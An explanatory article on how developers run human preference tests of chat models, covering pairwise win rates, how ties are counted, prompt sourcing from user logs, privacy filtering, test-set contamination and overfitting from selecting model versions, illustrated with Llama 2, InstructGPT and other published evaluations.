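# Human Preference Tests of Chat Models on Private Conversations, and Why Developers Run Them Alongside Instruction Benchmarks

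## How a human preference test of chat models works

A human preference test compares two chat models by showing people each model's reply to the same message and asking which is better. A chat model is a language model trained to answer users in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers use these tests to compare a new model with the one it replaces or with a competitor's. In June 2026, for example, Apple reported that its in-house graders preferred a new server model to the 2025 version on 64.7 percent of prompts, and the older version on 8.7 percent.

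Developers also run public benchmarks, which cost far less and which anyone can repeat. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built a widely used one, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, partly because they found human evaluation expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. All three criticisms are fair. Explaining why anyone still pays people to read replies requires some vocabulary and a close look at one real test.

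Each turn of a conversation is one user message and the model's reply to it. The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, which can be a single message or a whole conversation that ends in a user message. The model's reply to the prompt is the final response. In the tests described here, raters compare only the final responses. The developer pays the raters, who usually did not write the user messages. In a pairwise comparison, one rater judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better, often with a tie allowed. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

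Raters choose between two replies instead of giving each a mark out of five because marks from different studies can rarely be compared. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) explains that some people mark generously and others harshly, and that the first systems a person sees influence their later marks. A harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two replies is better. However, a pairwise verdict doesn't show how good either reply was, because two poor replies produce a winner just as two excellent ones do.

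### Instruction datasets and instruction benchmarks

An instruction dataset is a collection of tasks written as instructions, usually with example answers, and is used mainly for training. An instruction benchmark is a fixed, usually public, set of instructions used for testing, with a defined scoring method. People easily confuse the two because one collection can serve both purposes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lists Google's Flan collection among the instruction-following benchmarks, while *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began training its chat models on public instruction data that came out of the Flan work.

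Later projects tend to keep training and testing material apart. According to *LIFT* (2026), the 2025 benchmark IFBench has a separate training set, IFTrain, and tests models on held-out types of instruction. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) trained models on small, carefully selected subsets of an instruction dataset. Selection improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full dataset did better on a benchmark of instruction following.

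Instruction benchmarks come in a few main kinds, and they differ mostly in who or what does the scoring.

To make the oldest kind of instruction benchmark, researchers take an existing language-processing exercise, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, and put a written instruction in front of it. Flan and Super-NaturalInstructions both work this way. Since the exercise has a known answer, scoring mostly means comparing the model's output with that answer.

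In a newer kind of benchmark, a short program can check whether the model followed the instructions. Zhou and colleagues built one called IFEval, which has 541 prompts that draw on 25 types of instruction, such as staying under a word limit, avoiding commas, replying only in lowercase, or wrapping the output in a given format. To write the prompts, they attached one to three of these constraints to an ordinary request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited every prompt by hand. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in 76.9 percent of prompts. Models have improved so much since then that *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) starts from high IFEval scores and examines how robust they are.

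Two examples from Zhou and colleagues show the strength and the limit of this approach. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words, so a short enough reply that named the wrong builder would pass. Another prompt asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word first. The program can check the repetition but not whether the name is funny, which is presumably what the user cared about.

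For requests like that, some benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that takes the place of a rater. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 fixed two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge scores each answer or chooses between two. A later benchmark, Arena-Hard, takes 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the replies. As *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer.

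The order in which a model judge sees two answers can change its verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. To correct for this, they ran the judge in both orders and counted a win only when the verdicts matched. Some current benchmarks combine model judges with automatic checks. *ComplexIF* (2026) has multi-turn tasks in two parts, where a program checks the format constraints and a model judge handles the open-ended instructions.

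### One item from prompt to verdict

Meta's 2023 evaluation of Llama 2-Chat is a convenient historical example because Touvron and colleagues describe the procedure in unusual detail. Although those models are long out of date, Apple still tests its models through side-by-side comparison by human graders.

Meta's full set held over 4,000 prompts. The comparison with ChatGPT used 1,917 single messages and 2,256 multi-turn conversations from this set. Annotators had produced the conversations by chatting with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or a mixture of both. The prompts covered factual questions, writing, language assistance, recommendations and casual dialogue.

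Take one of the published multi-turn examples. A user asks how many of 60 jelly beans remain in a jar after someone removes 35 percent of them. The reply works out the answer, 39. The user then asks for the reasoning in more detail. All of this, up to and including the second request, is the prompt. (Touvron and colleagues file the example under reasoning, although elsewhere they write that the prompt set has no reasoning prompts.)

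Each model now writes its final response. Meta placed a system prompt before the conversation, which is a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. In it, Meta told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and in this comparison ChatGPT received the same text as Llama 2-Chat. Meta also limited the conversation and the response to 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).

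A rater then sees the prompt with the two responses side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. Meta assigned the labels at random for each pair so that a rater who tends to favor one side would not favor one model. The rater judges which response is better, defined in the question as "helpful while also being safe and honest", and picks one of seven answers, ranging from A being much better, through "About the same", to B being much better.

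The wording of that question can affect how often raters agree. Li and colleagues showed raters a single pair of conversations and varied only the question. When they asked which speaker was the interesting one, if one was interesting and the other boring, 86.7 percent of raters gave the same answer. When they asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, 69.6 percent did.

Three raters judged each pair of responses independently. The published results keep only wins, ties and losses, so they don't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

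When several people judge the same pair of replies, the test also needs a rule for combining their votes. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), in which law students and graduate researchers compared models, gives one such rule. If one rater prefers A and another calls a tie, the result is a preference for A. If one prefers A and another prefers B, the result is recorded as a disagreement, which later counts as a tie. A tie can therefore mean either that the raters found the replies equal or that they disagreed about which was better.

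### From verdicts to a win rate

Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest Llama 2-Chat model, won 36 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5 percent, and lost the remaining 32.5 percent.

What its win rate was depends on the ties. Counting wins alone gives 36 percent, which sounds like a defeat. Counting each tie as half a win gives 36 + 31.5 / 2 = 51.75 percent. Dropping the ties gives 36 / (36 + 32.5) = 52.6 percent. All three figures describe the same verdicts. The same arithmetic works on the figures that Apple published for AFM 3 Core, which runs on its devices, and AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on servers:

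| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B against ChatGPT | 36% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 51.75% | 52.6% |
| AFM 3 Core against its 2025 predecessor | 45.6% | 31.1% | 23.3% | 61.15% | 66.2% |
| AFM 3 Cloud against its 2025 predecessor | 64.7% | 26.6% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 88.1% |

Even a single document can count ties in different ways, which can mislead readers. Apple's 45.6 percent for AFM 3 Core on text is a share of all prompts, including undecided ones. For questions about images, Apple reports that graders preferred the same model "more than 61 percent" of the time, but that figure excludes undecided prompts. A reader who compares the two figures directly will conclude that the model gained more on images. With ties excluded from both, the text figure is higher, at about 66 percent.

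No way of counting ties is clearly correct, because it isn't clear what a tie means. Chatbot Arena's voting data has one label for an ordinary tie and another for two bad answers, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) notes, while Meta's scale had one label for both. Counting a tie as half a win assumes that a tie is evidence that the models are equal. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Ties made up 30 to 40 percent of the votes in the three arena datasets they studied. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The closeness of the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to the likelihood of a tie.

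Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found conflicting evidence. Among pairs of models with many votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent, but it rose to 21.1 percent among pairs whose head-to-head results were close. Lee measures closeness by direct results between two models, while Tang and colleagues use overall ratings, which may explain part of the conflict. Both factors probably cause ties. It is therefore better to publish wins, ties and losses separately, as Meta did for this comparison, so that readers can do their own calculations.

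The 52.6 percent figure means that, on the prompts where raters had a preference, they preferred Llama 2-Chat slightly more often than ChatGPT. It measures how often raters preferred the model, not by how much, so it does not mean the model was 2.6 percent better. If each of the 4,173 prompts counts once, Llama 2-Chat led by about 146 prompts. Chance in the choice of prompts alone would move the figure by roughly 1.8 percentage points in either direction, so the lead is small but probably real for prompts of this sort.

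Small changes in the set-up can affect the result more than chance does. When Meta repeated the comparison without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's wins rose from 36 to 44 percent overall, and to nearly 49 percent on single-turn prompts. The original gap between wins and losses was only 3.5 points. Such a result applies only to the two models under the settings tested.

Touvron and colleagues concluded that their model was on par with ChatGPT, but cautioned that 4,000 prompts do not cover real use, that the set had no coding prompts, and that different prompts or instructions to raters might have changed the outcome. "On par" also needs some care because, as Lee points out, a test that is too small can fail to separate two models even if they are not equal.

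Meta could have made many of these decisions differently, and five of them matter most for how much anyone should trust a preference test. The first is the source of the messages, which can come from real users, paid writers or an instruction dataset. The second is whether to use a private test set, whose prompts a developer or outside evaluator keeps unpublished and out of training. This guards against contamination, the presence of test prompts or their answers in a model's training data. The third is whether to use a fixed history, where every model sees the same earlier replies regardless of who wrote them, or a regenerated history, where each model writes its own replies to the same user messages. The fourth is whether raters judge only the final response or the whole conversation. The fifth is the number of raters, which also involves rater agreement, or how often different raters give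 the same verdict.

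## Real user messages compared with instruction datasets

The argument for testing on real user messages is that a test should resemble how people use a model, and that messages logged from a working product resemble that use but instruction datasets do not.

Whether a test should resemble real use depends on what the developer wants to learn. Realistic prompts are suited to predicting which of two models users will prefer, while harder or odder prompts are better for finding failures. Logs of real messages are also limited because people mostly ask a model for what they think it can do. When OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, it found that customers rarely sent GPT-3 any, so it hired people to write them. GPT-3's logs accurately showed how customers used it, but would have been a poor test of the instruction-following model that came next.

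The other two claims are empirical. Much of the early evidence comes from the same OpenAI project, InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

### What InstructGPT's users asked for

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts used to develop it came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Contractors sorted these prompts into ten kinds of use. The examples below paraphrase prompts that the researchers invented to resemble real ones.

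| Use | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who visits the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a dialogue with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
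| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | State the moral of the story supplied |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Pull the place names out of a news article |

Classification and both kinds of question answering, which are staples of collections like Flan, add up to about 18 percent, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57 percent.

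The table covers only some of what customers did with GPT-3. Its figures describe the prompts used to train and validate OpenAI's reward model (a model that predicts which reply a rater would prefer), not the test prompts. OpenAI also excluded prompts from customers' finished products, so a company's software that sorted thousands of emails a day with GPT-3 would not be counted. Classification therefore probably made up more than 3.5 percent of GPT-3's work. This matters less for a chat model, since the table does cover what people typed by hand.

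### The comparison with Flan and T0

To compare public instruction datasets with their own data, Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on Flan and another on T0, a similar dataset. Each copy was trained on about a million examples, and the researchers kept the saved version of each that scored best with the reward model. Raters who compared replies to customers' prompts preferred InstructGPT of the same size to the Flan model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent, each give or take 4 points.

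The researchers offer two explanations. First, people who build public datasets choose tasks that a program can score, such as classification, but customers mostly wanted other things. Second, it is hard to collect inputs for a public dataset that are as varied as the ones real people send.

Both explanations are plausible, but other causes also contributed to the 78 percent. InstructGPT had also learned from contractors' rankings of replies, while the Flan and T0 models had seen only example answers. A cleaner comparison uses the project's baseline model, a GPT-3 that also learned only from example answers. Against this baseline, the Flan model won 29.8 percent of the time, the T0 model 26.8 percent and InstructGPT 73.4 percent. Ouyang and colleagues call the Flan and T0 models "slightly worse" than the baseline, but win rates under 30 percent suggest a larger gap. The baseline had about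 13,000 training prompts and Flan had a million examples, so a shortage of data does not explain Flan's low win rate.

This result is good evidence for training on varied tasks with carefully written answers, but much weaker evidence for training on logged user messages. Customers wrote only 1,430 of those 13,000 prompts, about 11 percent. Contractors wrote the rest, along with the answers, so the model that beat Flan had learned mostly from contractors' work.

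InstructGPT also had an advantage because of where the test prompts came from. OpenAI took them from customers whose messages were not in the training data, but those customers used the same web page as the customers whose messages were, and they were writing for earlier versions of the same model. The researchers recognized this problem in the comparison with GPT-3 and ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A customer who wanted baby names from GPT-3 would type "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and let the model continue the list, while an InstructGPT user would simply ask. The results hardly changed, which supports the comparison with GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues report results for Flan and T0 only on the InstructGPT prompts.

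This experiment used Flan and T0 as training data, so it doesn't show how well they work as tests. A collection can be bad to train on and still rank models correctly. A more relevant result from the same project is that raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, even though InstructGPT did worse on translation and on two public reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. A developer who relied on those public tests alone would have kept GPT-3.

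### A public mix that tracked real requests

Later collections look more like requests to a chatbot than Flan and T0 do, so the argument may not hold for them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether it does.

AlpacaFarm combined 805 instructions from five open test sets and compared them with 200 real messages, selected by hand from those people had sent to a demo of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model. The paper tested eleven systems on both sets and used model judges instead of human raters to compute each system's win rate against the same OpenAI model. The win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (r² = 0.97, meaning that differences on one set account for 97 percent of the differences on the other). The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the systems, was 0.90, where 1 would be identical order.

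This is the best evidence against the need for real messages, but it has limits. The systems' win rates ranged from about 11 percent to 79 percent, and almost any sensible test will separate systems that far apart. The order was also less stable than the r² suggests. With eleven systems and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.90 means that at least one system moved two or more places. Six of the systems were within about ten points of each other, and with only 200 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about 7 points either way, so the changes in order may be noise. With that much uncertainty, the experiment can't show whether the public mix ranks close competitors correctly, and a developer comparing a new model with its current one is usually comparing close competitors.

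Real messages also helped produce the agreement. Dubois and colleagues used the demo conversations to guide their choice of which public datasets to combine, and they found that combining several mattered. They note that all the instructions, including the real ones, were fairly simple single messages.

### From a log to a test set

A developer has to prepare a sample of its logged conversations before giving it to raters. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT is several years old, but any developer would have to follow much the same steps.

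OpenAI collected prompts from the Playground rather than from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get there. Whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model in the Playground, an alert warned that OpenAI could use their prompts to train later models.

OpenAI next removed near-duplicates by checking for prompts that shared a long opening. People experimenting with a model often resend the same text with a small change at the end, and a developer learns little more from fifty versions of a request than from one.

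Then it limited each user to 200 prompts. (The appendix puts the limit at roughly 200 per organization, which would be stricter for a company with several users.) If one user sends 5,000 coding prompts and 100 others send ten writing prompts each, coding makes up 83 percent of the full log but 17 percent of the capped one. The cap shifts the log from reflecting the average message toward reflecting the average user.

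Heavy users supply most of the conversations in chat logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162, and 530 participants supplied 78 percent of the total.

OpenAI also split the data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training set and the test set. One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so a random split would have put prompts very similar to the test prompts in the training set.

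As a last step, OpenAI filtered the training prompts for personal information, but it did not do this for the test prompts, which its other rules did cover. Its stated worry was that the model might learn customers' private details, and a model does not learn from its test set. But raters read the test set, so a developer has a good reason to filter it too. Dubois and colleagues filtered theirs, dropping demo messages with identifying information, unsafe questions, and questions to the chatbot about itself. The demo's terms of use still prevented them from publishing the remaining 200 messages.

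Human preference tests require a person to read the user's message and the replies, which is a real disadvantage when the conversations are private. OpenAI now publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals, without this requirement. According to OpenAI (2026), automated systems classify messages stripped of identifying details, so that no person has to read private conversations.

Heavy filtering removes private details, which are often what a request is about. Garimella and Roy Chowdhury's study includes a close reading of 400 conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves. Nearly all of them also contained a request, which made little sense without the disclosure. One user described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Another had paid a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying, and wanted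 to know what to do. If a developer deletes every message like these, the test will contain only impersonal questions. Replacing names and places with invented ones would keep more of the original, although it takes more work.

OpenAI ended up with 3,196 test prompts from almost 1,800 customers, an average of 1.81 per customer. Contractors marked the intent of 7.9 percent of the test prompts as unclear. OpenAI told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and generally to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Both instructions are sensible, but they mean the comparison includes fewer of the garbled messages and specialist questions that real users send.

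### How the mix changes the winner

Once a developer has prompts, it has to decide how many of each kind to include, and that decision alone can reverse the result. The overall win rate is the average of the win rates for each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall win rate = (share of kind 1 × win rate on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × win rate on kind 2) + …

Suppose model A wins 60 percent of comparisons on writing prompts and 40 percent on coding prompts, with no ties. If the test is 70 percent writing and 30 percent coding, A's overall win rate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 percent. If those proportions are reversed, it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 percent. A wins the first test and loses the second, even though its win rate on each type of prompt is the same in both.

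A random sample from a log weights each kind of prompt by roughly how often users send it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different method. Meta first drew up a taxonomy of categories and subcategories meant to cover as many of the model's abilities as possible, then collected about 7,000 prompts, spread evenly over the subcategories within each category. About 10 percent of the prompts were easy, 30 percent medium and 60 percent hard.

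Meta's mix of prompts is very unlikely to match what its users send, but it may be reasonable. Raters often call a tie on easy questions, so hard prompts give a developer more decisive verdicts for its money. The mix also affects the overall win rate. If a new model won 50 percent of comparisons on easy prompts, 52 percent on medium ones and 60 percent on hard ones, Meta's mix would give it 56.6 percent overall. With the proportions of easy and hard prompts swapped, it would get 51.6 percent. Users who mostly ask easy questions would notice less improvement than the higher figure suggests.

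Meta reduced this problem by publishing separate win rates for nine groups of prompts, such as single-turn coding, multi-turn reasoning and Hindi. The largest Llama 3 model beat GPT-4 on multi-turn reasoning and coding but lost to it on prompts in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. A single win rate for the whole set would have depended mostly on how many Hindi prompts Meta included.

Covering each kind of prompt evenly also has a statistical advantage. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from the InstructGPT log would contain only about 19 extraction prompts, and with so few, chance alone can move a win rate by more than 20 points in either direction. With 100 prompts, it can move the rate by about 10 points. A developer can get the benefits of both approaches by collecting similar numbers of each kind of prompt and weighting the results by how often users send that kind. The weights require a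 log, or at least good statistics about one, but raters would not have to read the log.

But a taxonomy can only cover uses that somebody thought of. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations twice, once into OpenAI's 24 standard topics and once with a program that grouped similar conversations without a preset list. The second method revealed uses that the standard topics had hidden within broad categories. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2 percent of conversations. Current affairs made up 7 percent in Nigeria, and conversations about emotions and self-reflection made up 5.5 percent in Brazil. A test designer in California could easily leave out all three, but a random sample of logged conversations from those countries would include them.

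### Whose messages, and from when

Every log of user messages comes from the users of one product at one time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI had admitted customers from a waiting list for most of their project, and that the first people on that list were OpenAI employees. About 96 percent of their dataset was in English, and the true share may have been higher because the language-identification program made mistakes.

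ChatGPT's users look very different. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations, while programming was a fairly small share. United Nations University's summary of the study puts practical guidance at around 29 percent and notes that seeking information grew from 14 to 24 percent, while writing declined from 36 percent.

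These categories don't exactly match InstructGPT's ten, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who copied the 2022 proportions today would devote almost half of its test to generating text, even though users now often ask for advice and information.

The same three topics still led in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent of messages, and to more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. A text-only test set would miss all of these requests. The growth followed the release of a new image model in April 2026, which illustrates how changes to a product affect the messages users send it.

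Even a huge company's usage statistics cover only part of how people use its products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts but excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding tool, so OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represents business and technical use. The data also excludes people who give an age under 18 or have opted out of training on their data. A developer that sells mainly to software companies would be misled if it weighted its tests by these numbers.

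Filtering by language can also unintentionally skew the sample away from personal conversations. Many developers would start by keeping only the English conversations, since those are easiest to find raters for. Among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian participants, that would keep 88.6 percent of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, but only 68.7 percent of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or thoughts.

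The same people use chat models differently over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 participants with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points, and the share asking for information fell by 10.6 points. The participants do small online jobs for pay, and many are students, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups, but the direction of change was the same in all four countries.

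A developer can deal with drift by drawing a new sample of user messages every few months, but the new results are then not directly comparable with the old ones. If a model scores 54 percent in spring and 51 percent in autumn, the drop may be due to stronger competing models or to different prompts. Running the same pair of models on both the old and new prompts whenever the set changes shows how much of the difference comes from the prompts, but the developer has to pay raters for both sets.

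### Developers without a suitable log

A new company has no user messages, and an established one may not have permission to show its users' messages to raters. Either can use a public log instead. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain around a million conversations, and *ShareChat* (2025), a newer dataset, includes conversations from several products.

In one analysis in *ShareChat*, most of the conversations come from ChatGPT (101,989), followed by Perplexity (17,297), Grok (14,380), Gemini (7,402) and Claude (946).

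The public logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain real messages, but their users had chosen to chat through a non-standard website. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that this skews both collections toward technical users. A developer could partly correct the skew by counting the coding prompts and giving them less weight, but weighting can't add messages from people who never visited such a site.

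Developers more often pay people to write prompts. Many private test sets that developers describe as realistic come at least partly from hired writers, as Meta's Llama 2 conversations did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists four sources for the 2,000 prompts in a separate Llama 3 test of tool use: a public log, an existing benchmark, human annotators and synthetic generation.

The InstructGPT data gives some idea of how hired writers' prompts differ from users' prompts. In the set used to train the model on example answers, the median contractor prompt was 324 tokens long, compared with 67 for customers. Part of that gap arose because OpenAI had asked contractors to include several worked examples in some prompts. The difference in subject matter is harder to dismiss as artificial. Contractors marked 0.9 percent of that set's training prompts, most of which they had written, as containing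 sensitive content. The figure was 6.9 percent in the reward model's training set, where customers had written about 80 percent of the prompts. People writing prompts for work seem to avoid the embarrassing, angry or intimate things that users type when alone with a chatbot.

OpenAI also tried a compromise that other developers could copy, in which contractors wrote prompts for tasks that people actually wanted done. People applying for access to its models had described their intended uses. One contractor turned these applications into vague task descriptions that identified nobody, and others wrote prompts to fit them.

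## Why the test set is kept private and what secrecy costs

After collecting its prompts, a developer has to decide who may see them. A "private" test set can be unpublished, hidden from the team that trains the model, or held by an outside party, and each arrangement prevents a different problem.

The weakest protection is to leave the prompts unpublished, as the French developer Mistral does. Developers train models on text from the web, so a published prompt can end up in the training data of any later model. Keeping prompts off the web prevents that accident, but the developer's own staff can still train on them.

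Hiding the prompts from the training team keeps staff from tuning the model to the test. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's modeling teams had no access to the human-evaluation prompts, "to prevent accidental contamination or overfitting on the test set". Overfitting means fitting a model to the peculiarities of one test instead of improving it in general. An engineer who knows that the test contains forty requests for wedding speeches can order a few hundred other wedding speeches as training examples. Without copying anything from the test, she would raise the win rate by more than she improved the model for most users.

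If an outside party holds the prompts, runs the comparison and publishes every result, the developer also can't choose prompts that suit its model or hide a test it lost. But this gives the outside party that power instead. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) object in *MathArena* that the makers of private benchmarks can give some organizations access and refuse others. They avoid secrecy by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released.

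### How much contamination inflates scores

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns about contamination in a public benchmark that the company had helped to build. The benchmark consists of 500 real software problems, each with the fix that a human programmer wrote. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and said it would invest in privately written tests. It didn't estimate how many points the models had gained from contamination. It also found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4 percent of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed.

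Researchers who contaminate models on purpose can measure the gain. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks. The same model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 percent. (Honest training on 1.2 million clean examples beat both, at 61.2 percent.)

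Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates they found.

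They then trained models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. This matched the rate they had estimated for real training data. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on puzzles that had no reworded copy in the training data. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles, so the experiment shows the possible effect of contamination at a realistic rate but doesn't show that MuSR itself has been contaminated.

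Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found nearly the opposite. They trained small models from scratch on data with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but around 100 copies raised it to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank when solutions were long or when the models picked their words more randomly. Both studies could be right. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters, about a twentieth of Olmo 3's size, and may have been too small to learn anything general from the leaked solutions.

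For a developer comparing two models, inflation matters only if it affects one model more than the other. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The models are old (Llama 3 is among the newest), and testing with paraphrases can't detect contamination in a model that trained on paraphrases. Still, this is decent evidence that contamination from the web affects most models about equally.

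A developer's own test set is different, because only that developer is likely to train on it. Xiao and Cheng also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases' difficulty. Two of them fell 10 and 17 places in the ranking for one mathematics benchmark when paraphrases replaced the original questions. If a developer's modeling team had trained on the preference prompts, its model would have the same kind of advantage over rivals, which is a good argument for Meta's rule.

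A leaked preference prompt probably helps a developer less than a leaked mathematics problem, because a request for something like a wedding speech has no answer key, but it may still help a lot. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a model, taking 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same website, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons with a Llama model, respectively. Their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell slightly.

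Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, objects that a model judged these comparisons, so they don't show what human voters would prefer. A more innocent explanation for the gain is that conversations from a chat website may simply be better training material for a chat model than the data they replaced, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal that. Testing the three copies on chat prompts from an unrelated source would have helped separate the two explanations.

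### Overfitting without seeing a prompt

A training team can overfit to a test it has never seen, because it sees the results. Meta hid its prompts, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that tone, structure and length heavily influenced raters, and that Meta was optimizing these features in training. A simpler way to overfit is to choose between versions of a model by their win rates, and the effect of doing so is easy to calculate.

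If a developer compares a new model with an equally good rival on 500 prompts, and raters never call a tie, the true win rate is 50 percent, but the measured rate will vary by chance. The typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points.

Suppose the developer has 20 versions of its model, all as good as the rival. It tests every version and keeps the one with the highest win rate. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 win rates will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, or 4.2 percentage points (1.87 × 2.24). The developer would therefore see a win rate of about 54 percent for a version that is no better than the other 19.

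The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the developer normally tests every version on the same prompts. If the set happens to contain many requests that suit this family of models, all 20 win rates will be too high together, which doesn't help one version beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between versions affects the choice. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the average exaggeration for the best of 20 becomes 4.2 × √(1 − ρ). For different numbers of equal versions, it looks like this, in percentage points:

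| Versions tested | Independent errors | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The correlation depends on how similar the versions' replies are and how much raters' verdicts vary. A developer can estimate it from its own results.

Testing every version on the same prompts reduces how much the winner's score is overstated, but the scores still share any error that comes from the choice of prompts. If a developer uses the same 500 prompts for a year, that error affects every result, and hiring new raters won't remove it. If each winner also becomes the starting point for the next 20 versions, later versions will accumulate traits that happen to suit those 500 prompts.

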